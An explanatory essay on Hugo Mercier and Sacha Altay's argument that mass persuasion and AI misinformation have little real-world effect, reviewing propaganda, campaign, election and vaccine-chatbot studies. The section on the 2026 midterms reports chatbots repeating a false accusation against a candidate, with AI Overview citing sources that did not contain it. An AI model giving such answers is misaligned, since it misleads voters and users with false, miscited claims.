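# Hugo Mercier and Sacha Altay on whether AI persuasion has real-world influence

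## Why does Hugo Mercier think mass persuasion usually fails?

Hugo Mercier is a cognitive scientist at the Institut Jean Nicod in Paris who studies how people reason and decide whom to believe. Sacha Altay studies misinformation and has written several papers with him. Both doubt that artificial intelligence will do much to mislead the public, a position they have defended since 2023 with their colleague Felix Simon. Yet they also ran an experiment in which a few minutes with a chatbot improved people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. The dispute is over whether such persuasion can change what large numbers of people think and do in ordinary life.

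An attitude is how someone evaluates a thing, an intention is what they say they will do, and behaviour is what they do. A man who comes to think the flu vaccine is safe has changed his attitude. If he says he will get vaccinated this winter, he has formed an intention. His behaviour changes only when he gets the vaccine. At each step, some people don't go on to the next, so researchers can learn little about behaviour by measuring attitudes alone.

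### The evolutionary argument

Mercier, in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), attacks the idea that ordinary people believe whatever demagogues, preachers and advertisers tell them. He holds that nearly all mass persuasion, meaning any attempt to change very many minds at once, fails. In a long interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours he set out the evolutionary reasoning behind this, which he credits to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague. It runs roughly as follows:

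1. Communication lasts only if senders and receivers both gain from it on average.
2. If receivers lost by listening, evolution would favour those who stopped, much as animals that live in caves lose the sight they cannot use.
3. Humans have not stopped. They rely on what others tell them far more than any other ape does.
4. So humans must have ways of sorting useful messages from harmful ones.

Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach. A sick or lame gazelle cannot do this, so the dogs can rely on the jump as a sign of fitness, and both sides avoid a pointless chase. But a foetus has no reliable way to show its mother how much food it needs, so the two release large amounts of hormones to counteract each other, without communicating any information.

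Mercier thinks humans began as sceptics and became more open as they got better at checking what others told them, rather than starting out gullible and slowly learning suspicion. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a human who points to show them where something is, because they have little reason to trust anyone, and our early ancestors may have been similar.

The conclusion is about averages, so listening can benefit people overall even if many particular lies succeed. The argument is also about the small groups in which humans evolved, where listeners usually knew the speaker. Mercier grants that the modern world is very different, but he thinks its main effect is to make people reject too much. He says people who refuse vaccines or think an election was stolen have all heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it. That is true, but they also accepted the false account, so the same cases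 show poor judgment about which claims to believe as well as excessive caution.

### Open vigilance

Mercier calls these sorting mechanisms open vigilance. Because people check what they hear, they can be open to a great deal of it. In the most basic check, listeners compare a claim with what they already believe. If the claim clashes with those beliefs, they need a good argument or a trusted source to accept it. Their trust depends on whether the speaker seems competent and motivated to tell them the truth.

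Suppose a woman hears that the tap water in her street is unsafe. She has drunk it for twenty years without trouble, so she dismisses the claim unless she has another reason to believe it. If her neighbour fills a glass at her sink and the water comes out brown, she can see the evidence for herself and may change her mind immediately. If he has no such evidence but works as a chemist for the water company, he probably knows whether the water is safe. He is also probably being honest, because he will live next door for years and would face consequences for lying. But if he sells water filters, his expertise gives her little reason to believe him, because he gains from frightening her.

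Mercier thinks mass persuasion usually fails because people have little to judge the message by except their prior beliefs. They usually know little about the sender's competence and suspect the sender's motives, and the message has no room for a long argument. If a filter company sends out a leaflet saying the water is unsafe, for example, most people who thought the water was fine will throw the leaflet away, and those who already distrusted the water will agree.

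Some of this has good experimental support. In the laboratory, people who feel sure of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle switch readily when someone shows them why it is wrong. When people learn that someone else's estimate of, say, the length of the Nile differs from theirs, they move about a third of the way towards it. Mercier counts only about two documented cases of a "backfire effect", in which corrections harden false beliefs, against dozens or hundreds of experiments in which people moved towards the evidence, though not very far. He also says that tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds, contrary to the popular idea of brainwashing.

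Mercier does admit a systematic weakness in how people judge claims. When ten people repeat a claim, listeners tend to treat them as ten independent witnesses, even if all ten heard it from the same person.

### Nazi propaganda and American campaigns

If the theory is right, even lavish campaigns should move few people. Hitler's speeches appear to have had little effect on the Nazi vote, although his rise looks like an obvious counterexample. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) traced 455 public appearances that Hitler made between March 1927 and March 1933, before a combined audience of an estimated 4.5 million people or more. They compared changes in the Nazi vote in counties within ten kilometres of a speech with changes in similar counties further away. Because Hitler chose his venues deliberately, they matched counties on factors including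 the size of the electorate, the earlier Nazi vote, local party membership, distance to an airfield and visits by Joseph Goebbels. Most of the estimated effects were below one per cent of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any differed reliably from zero.

The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, when Hitler's speeches did win votes, though far too few to change the result. President Hindenburg had cut the campaign to six days and stayed out of it himself, while Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances.

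The study measures only what a visit from Hitler added to the rest of the Nazi campaign, and a different part of that campaign seems to have worked better. In *Going Viral*, Caprettini, Caesmann and colleagues (2025) followed 622 voting precincts in Hamburg through six elections around two large Nazi marches in April 1932. The party's vote share rose by almost two percentage points more along the route than in the least exposed areas, though in some places the marches drove voters away. Up to half of the total effect came from its spread through social ties. The researchers inferred those ties from how the 1918 influenza had moved between neighbourhoods.

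That last finding means Selb and Munzert may have underestimated the effect of Hitler's speeches. They left out counties next to a speech in case its influence had spread across the border, but the ties in Hamburg had little to do with physical distance. If the speeches' influence spread in the same way, it also reached some of the comparison counties. Even so, two points is a small part of the Nazi party's rise from under 3% of the vote in 1928 to over 37% in July 1932.

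Propaganda had more effect once the Nazis controlled the state. In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) analyzed surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Germans born in the 1920s and 1930s still had much more negative views of Jews than other Germans did. The effect was greatest in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, and Voigtländer and Voth think that schools probably contributed more to it than radio or cinema. These findings are compatible with a theory of open vigilance, since children have few prior beliefs to check a lesson against and usually have good reason to trust a teacher. But they conflict with the claim that mass persuasion nearly always fails, unless that claim covers only places where people can hear the other side.

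American elections are such places, and researchers there can randomly assign who hears from a campaign. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments, which are randomised studies in ordinary life, where people are free to ignore the message. A few of the 40 used natural comparisons instead of random assignment. The campaigns used mail, phone calls, door-to-door visits and advertising. Contact within two months of a general election shifted vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

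They then added nine studies with a canvassing organisation, seven of them randomised. Voters first answered dozens of questions on many topics in an online survey. Later, a canvasser came to their door with either a persuasive script or an unrelated one, and the voters then answered a follow-up survey about the candidates. With these studies included, the average effect of personal contact close to a general election was 0.58 points, and the interval still included zero (−0.50 to 1.66).

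The same canvassers could persuade people in other circumstances. In a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points, measured a week after the visit. Across earlier experiments on ballot measures, campaigns gained 3.2 points on average (1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so the evidence is weaker than Kalla and Broockman suggest when they describe clear effects. In Ohio in August 2016, the canvassers moved support in the Senate race by roughly six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

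Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by party labels and competing messages. Close to a general election, voters know each candidate's party and have already heard both sides' arguments, so another visit tells them nothing they want to use. In a primary or a ballot measure, voters have no party label to go by, so a canvasser can tell them something new. This fits open vigilance fairly well, but it is less consistent with the slogan that mass persuasion fails, because the same people who ignored one message acted on another when they had less to check it against. The Ohio result also shows why the date of the follow-up matters so much, since a survey in early September would have found that the persuasion worked.

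### Beliefs that people do not act on

Millions of people nevertheless say they believe things that are plainly false. Mercier explained this to 80,000 Hours by distinguishing intuitive beliefs from reflective ones. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, and people act on them without further thought. A woman who sees brown water, for example, stops drinking it. People can be just as confident in their reflective beliefs, but these have little effect on what they do.

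An employee who sees her boss shredding documents is frightened, and either keeps quiet or contacts a journalist anonymously. But people who believe that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 tend to tell anyone who will listen, apparently without fear that the agency will retaliate.

Pizzagate, the 2016 rumour that Hillary Clinton and her associates were abusing children in a Washington pizza restaurant, looks similar. A person who thought children were captive in a building across town would call the police or try to get in. One man went in with a rifle that December, but the others who believed the story mostly talked and posted about it. Believing in a flat Earth requires even less action, and believers get company and the pleasure of thinking they know something that all the scientists have missed. An outrageous claim may also prove a person's loyalty to a small group by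 making them unwelcome everywhere else, although Mercier calls this idea hypothetical.

Other false beliefs justify what people wanted to do anyway. European doctors defended bloodletting with an elaborate theory of bodily fluids, but about a third of the world's cultures have practised it, most of them without having heard of that theory. Opponents of vaccination have claimed at different times and places that it causes autism, makes people sterile or turns them into cows. Because the reluctance persists while the reasons change, Mercier infers that the reluctance comes first. If so, answering the reasons one by one should do little to remove it. Mercier has tested a chatbot that answers questions about vaccines, which bears on this prediction.

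Mercier's argument therefore depends heavily on behaviour. If people profess a false belief but do not act on it, he can say they were not deeply persuaded, and if they do act, he can say they already wanted to. Used loosely, these two answers would rule out any counterexample. A message would count against his view if it led people to do something costly that they were not already inclined to do, and that similar people who missed the message did not do.

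Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, put a milder version of this to him, suggesting that there was some "bait-and-switch" in setting reflective beliefs aside. Mercier partly agreed, saying that people are less vigilant about beliefs that have no personal consequences for them, and that such beliefs can still do great harm to society. Wiblin gave nuclear power as an example, and Mercier agreed. Public fear of it helped push Germany to close its reactors, and thousands of people died from the pollution of the coal plants that ran instead. None of this required people to change how they lived. Mercier attributes the fear to intuitions about contamination rather than propaganda, but a successful propagandist could exploit the same gap in vigilance, since a vote also has almost no personal consequences for the voter.

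### Vigilant people and successful liars

In *Book Review*, on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, the reviewer agrees with the book that people are not gullible and have good tools for judging what they hear, but denies that deception is therefore rare or unsuccessful. The reviewer argues that failed propaganda in modern states is weak evidence of how well people deceive each other face to face, which is where the relevant abilities evolved.

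Some of the examples used against Mercier come from his own book. It opens with a man who posed as a doctor with a lost wallet and talked him out of twenty euros. Mercier explains that once he believed the man was a doctor, lending him money made sense, and that calling a respectable stranger a fraud is embarrassing. The reviewer replies that every society has such conventions, and people ready to exploit them. Vigilance may even make fraud more convincing. The anthropologist Manvir Singh argues that shamans compete to convince observers of their powers, and in the reviewer's reading this competition drives them to ever more elaborate performances.

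The most damaging objection is simpler. If people reject messages that clash with their views, they are easily swayed by messages that fit them. The filter company only needs to find the people on the street who already distrust the water.

Mercier discussed cases of this kind in the interview, though not in response to the review. He explains them by existing demand. Sick people want to do something, so they find a healer, and gamblers don't need to be talked into going to a casino. Wiblin pressed him on multilevel marketing, in which sellers hope to earn from the sales of the people they recruit and most end up losing money. Mercier guessed that the typical loss was small and the work fairly sociable, but said he did not know the data. He also thinks people lose more often by trusting too little than by trusting too much, as when a man who never lends his neighbour a drill never learns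 that he could have borrowed a ladder.

Demand for a lie explains why people accept it, but doesn't show that they would have been as badly off without the liar. The reviewer's argument seems stronger on this point. It is still unclear how common such harm is, since both sides argue from individual cases. Kalla and Broockman's experiments can't settle the question either, because they tested open attempts to win votes, not lies aimed at people who were ready to believe them.

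## Why do Altay, Mercier and Simon think fears of AI misinformation are overblown?

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation were overblown. Generative AI creates text, images, audio or video on request, which makes it much cheaper to produce lies for people who are ready to believe them. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, commentators were predicting a "tech-enabled Armageddon". The paper responds to three fears: that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive), improve its quality, and let propagandists tailor lies to each person.

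Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside a fourth fear, that honest users might pass on chatbots' mistakes, because they saw no clear way for these mistakes to spread and become a serious risk to society. An incident in the 2026 American midterms suggests they dismissed this fear too quickly.

### Quantity

Propagandists used to need many people to write articles and run fake accounts. AI can now do much of that work for almost nothing, so false stories might crowd out true ones. Researchers had identified over 1,200 AI-generated fake news sites by 2024, a tenfold increase, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026).

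Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a false story has no effect until someone sees it. Producing more misinformation would increase consumption only if people wanted more than they could find, and it is already plentiful and free. Conspiracy theories, for example, are easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that the difference comes from demand.

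In January 2026, Altay told Williams, the host of the *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast*, that misinformation makes up 1 to 5% of the news people come across on social media, and that about 1% of users do most of the reading and sharing of it. These users tend to distrust institutions and hold strong political views. They also see mainstream news, but reject it. Altay compared the supply of misinformation to a shop's stock of umbrellas, because umbrella sales depend on rain rather than on how many the shop orders.

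The other limit is people's attention. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that an opinion piece might cost a few thousand dollars to commission, but getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook would cost a lot more. AI therefore removes the smaller expense. He guessed that one in a hundred of those who click would finish the piece. Altay also described studies that recorded people's phone screens every couple of seconds during the last US presidential campaign. On average, people saw content about Donald Trump for less than three seconds a day.

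This is a good answer to the fear that lies will swamp the general public. It is less reassuring about the small group who want lies, because AI may supply them with material that people could not easily have made by hand. Williams's co-host, Henry Shevlin, gave the example of Amelia, a purple-haired anti-immigration activist in a British game meant to prevent radicalisation. Opponents of immigration adopted her and used AI to make huge numbers of images of her, and Shevlin suspected that the joke would otherwise have faded much sooner. Altay accepted that this was possible but said most successful memes are just a picture with a caption.

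The 1 to 5% figure covers stories that fact-checkers have rejected or that come from unreliable outlets, but not accurate reports that a trusted outlet selects in a misleading way. Altay thinks mistakes by trusted outlets are the bigger problem, because so many people believe them.

### Quality

AI might also make lies more convincing. The Regulatory Review cites research in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases.

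Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that liars have had Photoshop for decades but often just crop a photograph or give it a false date, which researchers call a "cheapfake". This works because their audience cares more about whether the story supports its side than about the quality of the fake. The source also matters more than the picture. People will believe a shaky phone video from the BBC over a flawless one from a stranger, because the BBC has a reputation to lose. Mercier made the same point about *The New York Times*, whose photographs readers have long trusted even though photographs could always be faked.

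Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue from how little misinformation people read compared with reliable news. They estimate that AI would have to help misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it helps reliable news for misinformation to gain more overall. For example, if 98 of every 100 news stories people read are reliable and AI makes those 1% more appealing, people read about one more of them. The two false stories would have to become about 50% more appealing to gain as much. But this compares only the number of stories read, and an extra true story about the weather does not cancel out an extra false one about a candidate.

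Simon and Altay (2025) gave up part of this argument in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a long essay on AI and elections. They assume that cheap, polished content helps liars more than newsrooms, which have reputations to protect and had more money to begin with. They also expect convincing fakes to replace some cheapfakes, now that a convincing fake takes minutes to make. Their case therefore rests mainly on demand and trust in sources, and less on the idea that AI will help liars and newsrooms equally.

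### Personalisation

Political campaigns have long used personal data to send different adverts to different groups, which is called microtargeting. They could not afford to write a separate message for every voter, but with AI they can. If a message that fits a person's views and worries is more persuasive, millions of such messages might shift an election.

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that AI does not make it cheaper to reach people, that microtargeting has small effects, and that language models have no direct information about their users. The last claim soon became outdated, because by 2025 ChatGPT and Google's Gemini could remember users' preferences, and researchers had shown that models such as GPT-4 could guess people's locations and occupations from their Reddit posts.

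Simon and Altay acknowledge both developments, but doubt that tailoring adds much. They cite an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but those tailored to the reader did no better than the others. Other researchers have found that people dislike messages that seem too personal, and that such messages can backfire when they come from a party the reader doesn't already support. Campaigns also make little use of what is available. After the 2024 election, the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs reported that most campaign teams had used AI for jobs like drafting emails and organising events.

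Mercier takes personalisation more seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that if AI does become more persuasive than what already exists, personalisation will be the reason. He said the philosopher Peter Singer would convince far more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. Mercier doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale, because people don't have the time. He also thought that an argument written for one person would give them little to pass on to friends, which is how a lot of persuasion spreads. But he said he knew little about language models, and a chatbot can already hold millions of separate conversations.

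In a footnote to their 2023 paper, Altay, Mercier and Simon called the idea that chatbots might befriend people and then feed them misinformation "entirely speculative". Two years later, Simon and Altay devoted a section to relationships with AI. They argue that people rarely change their politics to match a husband or wife, so an AI companion is unlikely to have more influence. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, people mostly choose partners who already agree with them, which leaves little for either partner to change.

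### The 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. Simon and Altay collected counts of AI content from several of these elections:

| Where | What researchers or companies counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than two dozen |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 cases |
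| EU and France | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes in both elections | 11 cases |
| Bangladesh | Content checked by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Misinformation examples collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |

These figures show that the predicted flood of AI misinformation did not happen. They don't measure votes, and they are less informative about how much AI content people saw, because an item was counted only if someone recognised it as AI-made. If AI articles pass for human ones as often as the research on quality suggests, the figures would miss many of them.

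Simon and Altay answer that if AI had swayed huge numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in the polls or in turnout, even with poor data. That seems right for a very large effect. But polls often miss by a few points, so they could not reveal a shift of half a point. Simon and Altay accept this and say the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

Altay, Mercier and Simon expect any effects of AI misinformation to be small because they think mass persuasion usually fails. In one American experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect.

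But a small effect can decide a close election. Suppose a million people vote and one candidate leads by 2,000 votes. At Kalla and Broockman's rate of one voter in 800, persuasion would switch 1,250 votes and reverse the result. Timing might make this worse. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* warns of last-minute attempts to deter people from voting and fake events that are difficult to debunk.

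The best-known example comes from Slovakia, where a faked audio clip spread widely two days before the 2023 parliamentary election. It made the pro-European candidate appear to be involved in rigging the vote, and a pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay say the clip's effect is unclear. They think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain both its popularity and the result. More generally, they argue that voter suppression, intimidation of election officials and lies from politicians do more damage than AI. This is a good reason to prioritize those problems, but it doesn't rule out a fake deciding a close race.

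The "yet" in Simon and Altay's title reflects several reservations. Their argument is about democracies, and they say the evidence from autocracies is thin. Technology companies give independent researchers little data, and Simon and Altay cannot rule out that an AI company might bias its own chatbot for political reasons. They expect people to trust chatbots more as the answers become more accurate. They also accept that overreacting to AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

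### Deepfakes and trust

Fakes might do harm even if they fool nobody. The Soufan Center (2026) warns that audiences may stop believing any source at all, which some hostile governments would count as a success. A dishonest politician could also dismiss a genuine recording as AI-generated, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim in 2024 that photographs of crowds at a Kamala Harris event were fake, though thousands of people had been there.

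Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that liars were already dismissing real evidence as fake before generative AI. Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2017, years before ChatGPT. They think whether a denial works depends mostly on partisanship and on how much people already trust the person making it.

A small German experiment by Weikmann and colleagues provides some direct evidence of damage to trust. People who saw a deepfake rated all types of media as less credible, even after learning that it was fake. Simon and Altay reply that participants saw only one short video and that nobody checked whether the effect lasted. They expect people to rely more on established news outlets instead of doubting everything. They also think alarming stories about AI may themselves reduce trust in elections, though they expect that effect to be small too.

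Altay told Williams that people adapted to doctored photographs through social norms and reputation, and that they would do the same with video. Shevlin objected that new technology can weaken norms, as file sharing weakened the norm against music piracy, and mentioned a manipulated picture of a protester that the White House had recently shared. Altay expected such cases to make people angry and raise their standards, but called this "just a prediction". He accepted that people may find it harder to trust sources they don't already know, which would hurt honest newcomers and matter most in countries without a trusted press. Mercier similarly conceded to 80,000 Hours that governments can increase mistrust by flooding people with noise where trust is already low.

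### The 2026 midterms

By late 2026, propagandists were using AI in earnest. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, a review for the website Lawfare, describes Iranian state propagandists who used the chatbot Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor of Russia's Sputnik Moldova who used it to churn out articles. AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of such campaigns, but it is still unclear whether they influence public opinion. The people who feared that AI would produce more and better propaganda were therefore right, but the sceptics' main claim was always about the propaganda's effects.

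Two weeks later, on 20 October, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Early voting had begun the day before. Jessica Brandt describes the case in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published on the eve of election day. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that had spread a similar accusation against Tim Walz in the previous election cycle.

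The next morning, the monitoring company NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention it. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September. Brandt thinks the tools picked up the claim because there was no authoritative rebuttal yet, a gap researchers call a data void.

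Simon, Altay and Mercier set this fear aside in 2023. Simon and Altay discussed it in 2025, but were reassured that Google's AI answers avoided some topics and otherwise linked to sources. Neither precaution worked in this case. They had also argued that AI can do little to make a source seem more trustworthy, but here Google repeated an anonymous account's accusation as its own answer. They had warned, however, that AI content could have more influence in a data void. They also cite a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and 27% trusted it for this.

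The video's audience of 850,000 does not show whether it lost Talarico any votes. Some viewers must have lived outside Texas, and others would never have voted for him or did not believe the accusation. NewsGuard's test shows that voters who asked the chatbots whether anyone had accused him of sexual abuse could have read false answers, but not how many voters asked.

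## What did their own vaccine chatbot change, and did behaviour follow?

In the Talarico case, chatbots gave people false answers. Altay and Mercier had earlier worked with Anne-Sophie Hacquin and Coralie Chevallier to build and test a chatbot that gave accurate answers about COVID-19 vaccines. They reported in *Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (online 2021, print 2023) that it made French people more favourable to vaccination. The chatbot was scripted, so users picked questions from a menu and read answers the researchers had written in advance. It was not a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on vast amounts of text that composes new replies in open conversation.

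### Why answer questions one by one?

People who read a leaflet meant to change their minds usually think of objections. Nobody is there to answer those objections, so their views don't change. In a small group, someone can reply, which probably explains why discussion changes more minds than a list of arguments. But no health service can send a doctor to talk to every hesitant person.

Altay and colleagues tried to get around this by collecting the most common objections and writing an answer to each. The answers would make a long text if printed together, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one reader. A chatbot lets someone worried about side effects read only about those. The design follows from Mercier's idea of open vigilance.

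According to *Information Delivered by a Chatbot Has a Positive Impact on COVID-19 Vaccines*, the Communication Initiative's summary of the paper, the team chose the questions by surveying a representative sample of the French public about their reasons for accepting or refusing a COVID-19 vaccine, and by consulting press articles that refuted common myths. Several vaccination experts checked the answers. The chatbot had 51 questions and answers. It opened with a choice of six questions, such as whether the vaccines were safe, and each answer led to further questions and to links where users could check the claims. At any point, users could ask why they should trust the chatbot, and read who had made it, who had paid for it and why.

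### The French experiment

In late December 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 701 French participants either to use the chatbot for as long as they liked or to read a 93-word text about how vaccines work. Half of the chatbot users spent between 5 and 12 minutes on it.

The researchers included the short text because people in a study often guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The text can't have removed this problem entirely, because someone who has just read ten minutes of reassuring answers has a much better idea of what the researchers want than someone who has read one paragraph. The team also didn't intend the text as a serious alternative to the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot works better than a long leaflet.

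CNRS's *Chatbot for addressing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, a press release from the French research organisation that employs Mercier, reports 338 people in the chatbot group and 305 in the control group. Neither the press release nor the paper's abstract accounts for the other 58 of the 701 participants. If the two groups started out about equal in size, most of the missing people came from the control group, so it is unlikely that the chatbot looked good only because annoyed users had given up on it.

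Before using the chatbot, 145 of the 338 people in that group (43%) had positive attitudes to the vaccines. Afterwards, 199 did (59%). The number who said they would refuse a vaccine fell from 123 (36%) to 99 (29%). CNRS describes these changes as a 37% increase and a 20% decrease, which is correct relative to the starting numbers but sounds larger than a rise of 16 percentage points and a fall of 7. In the control group, attitudes barely changed.

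The paper reports the difference between the two groups as a regression coefficient, β, which was 0.23 for attitudes and 0.12 for intentions. β is expressed in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how widely people's answers spread. On the simplest reading, the chatbot group ended up 0.23 SD more favourable to the vaccines than the control group. In men's height, 0.23 SD is about a centimetre and a half. Some researchers also convert the group variable into SDs before calculating β, and if that was done here, the real gaps are about twice as large. On either reading, the effect on intentions was about half the effect on attitudes, so some people who came to think better of the vaccines were still no more willing to have one.

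The chatbot also worked on the third of participants who had started out most negative, with no sign of a backfire effect. The number of refusers fell by a fifth, which counts somewhat against Mercier's view that the reluctance comes before the reasons, though the four-fifths who still refused fit his view better.

People who spent longer with the chatbot changed their minds more. But the researchers did not control how long anyone used it, and people who were already changing their minds may have kept reading.

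### One or two weeks later

When the researchers surveyed both groups again in early January 2021, the groups no longer differed significantly in attitudes or intentions. Altay and colleagues offer two explanations, either of which would produce the same survey result. The chatbot's effect may have lasted while news coverage of the French vaccination campaign raised the control group to the same level. Or the effect may have soon faded, and the news then raised both groups equally.

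The researchers lean towards the first explanation but say the evidence is inconclusive. A survey a day or two after the conversation might have shown which was correct. The answer hardly matters to a health ministry, because people who had never seen the chatbot were soon about as favourable as those who had. At best, its users became favourable a week or two earlier. The chatbot might have more effect in a country with little news coverage of vaccines, or for a vaccine that nobody is discussing.

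Both explanations also require news coverage to have improved people's attitudes within two weeks. This fits poorly with Mercier's claim about mass persuasion, though he could reply that the coverage gave people new facts to weigh, from outlets they already trusted.

The experiment measured attitudes and intentions, so it did not show whether anyone got vaccinated. Few participants could have had a vaccine by the second survey anyway, because the French campaign was only just starting.

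The researchers did ask about one kind of behaviour, trying to convince other people. In the chatbot group, 45% said they had since done this, typically with between two and five people, and 72% of those, about a third of the group, said they had used information from the chatbot. When asked about sharing the chatbot itself, 38% were willing to, mostly with people they knew. These are participants' own accounts, and nobody asked the people they talked to whether their minds had changed, so CNRS goes too far when it concludes that a chatbot can reach a very large audience indirectly. The question about convincing others also referred to "their position", which for some participants was that the vaccines were a bad idea.

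### The chatbot or the information?

The chatbot group read far more than the control group and were told who the source was. Either difference could have produced the effect, whether or not people chose their own questions. Brand and Stafford (2022) separated these possibilities in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*. They translated the French answers into English, updated them with news such as the reports of blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, and had an epidemiologist check them. They then arranged them into 20 short question-and-answer dialogues.

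In May 2021 they recruited 716 British adults who had earlier said they were against COVID-19 vaccines or neutral about them. Everyone first read who the researchers were and that they had no links to drug companies, and then read four dialogues. Half of the participants chose their dialogues, and the other half received them at random.

Refusals fell from 53% to 44% overall, much as they had in France. Choosing the questions did not increase the effect. Refusals fell from 54% to 47% among people who chose and from 53% to 42% among those who did not, a difference small enough to be chance. People who chose did not find the dialogues more engaging either.

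The fall in refusals came mostly from people becoming undecided rather than deciding to get vaccinated. Of the 93 people who moved towards vaccination, 62 went from "no" to "undecided", 25 from "undecided" to "yes", and six from "no" to "yes".

Brand and Stafford also describe an earlier experiment by Altay, Mercier and others on genetically modified food. A chatbot improved attitudes more than a short description of the technology or a statement of the scientific consensus did, but no more than a single page with all the counterarguments. People spent longer reading that page than using the chatbot. When they had the choice, they tended to pick the arguments that matched their own concerns, but this didn't make them easier to persuade.

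So the information seems to have caused most of the change, perhaps helped by the explanation of who was providing it. But Brand and Stafford gave every group the information, so they can't rule out that some participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also considered whether answers changed because people recruited for their extreme views tend to give milder answers the second time, but the participants most opposed to vaccination were the least likely to change their answers.

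These results weaken the case for dialogue that Altay and colleagues began with. A leaflet can answer people's objections if its writers know them. People still have to read it, though, and a chatbot may have an advantage there. The French participants spent longer with their chatbot than the median of four minutes that British participants spent on the dialogues. But all of them had agreed to take part in a study, whereas someone who finds a chatbot through a health ministry's website can close it after a few seconds.

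Later attempts to change attitudes have had mixed results. *KIDIVAX* (Mercier, Pasquinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that Mercier and Chevallier later helped run in about 400 French schools. The trial tested a scripted chatbot and classroom activities about vaccination. According to ScienceUpFirst's *Interventions to reduce vaccine hesitancy among adolescents*, both improved attitudes among nearly 9,000 students. But LSHTM's *Mixed effectiveness of chatbots in increasing COVID-19 vaccine confidence in Asia* reports that in a trial in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore, using a chatbot for a week did not raise confidence overall. The more than 2,000 participants were guardians of children or older people who were unvaccinated or had put off a dose, and they may have been harder to persuade than French teenagers.

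### From intention to vaccination

Researchers were slow to measure whether vaccine chatbots affect uptake, the share of people who get a vaccine. The Communication Initiative summarises a review of six such chatbots, all evaluated only on users' self-reports soon afterwards. Three newer trials followed people for longer or checked what they did, and their results conflict.

The least encouraging study is by Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children had not, or might not have, been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Some parents saw no message, some spent at least three minutes reading their government's material about the vaccine, and the rest talked for three minutes to GPT-4o,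 an OpenAI LLM. The researchers instructed it to encourage vaccination, either in its usual style or in short, chatty replies.

Immediately afterwards, parents who had used the chatbot rated themselves more likely to vaccinate their child within a year than a control group who had seen no message. The difference was 0.48 SD for the chatbot's usual style and 0.33 SD for the chatty one. The government material did at least as well, at 0.53 SD, or about 13 points on a 100-point scale according to ReachMD, a medical news site. After 45 days, only parents who had read the government material were still more willing than the control group. No group reported more vaccinations than the control group.

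*Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (2025) is an earlier analysis of 930 parents. The researchers told the chatbot each parent's main reason for hesitating so that it could address that reason first, as Altay and colleagues had hoped a chatbot would. Parents chose to spend 70 seconds longer with the chatbot in its usual style than with the government text. Yet American parents who used the chatbot were no more likely to click on a link for booking a vaccination at a pharmacy.

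In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the comparison is a hard test for the chatbot, because few parents at home would spend three minutes reading a government web page. They also suggest that 45 days may have been too short, and that a conversation does nothing about a lack of time, money or access to a doctor. The chatbot changed parents' minds for a while, but it did not make vaccination easier to arrange.

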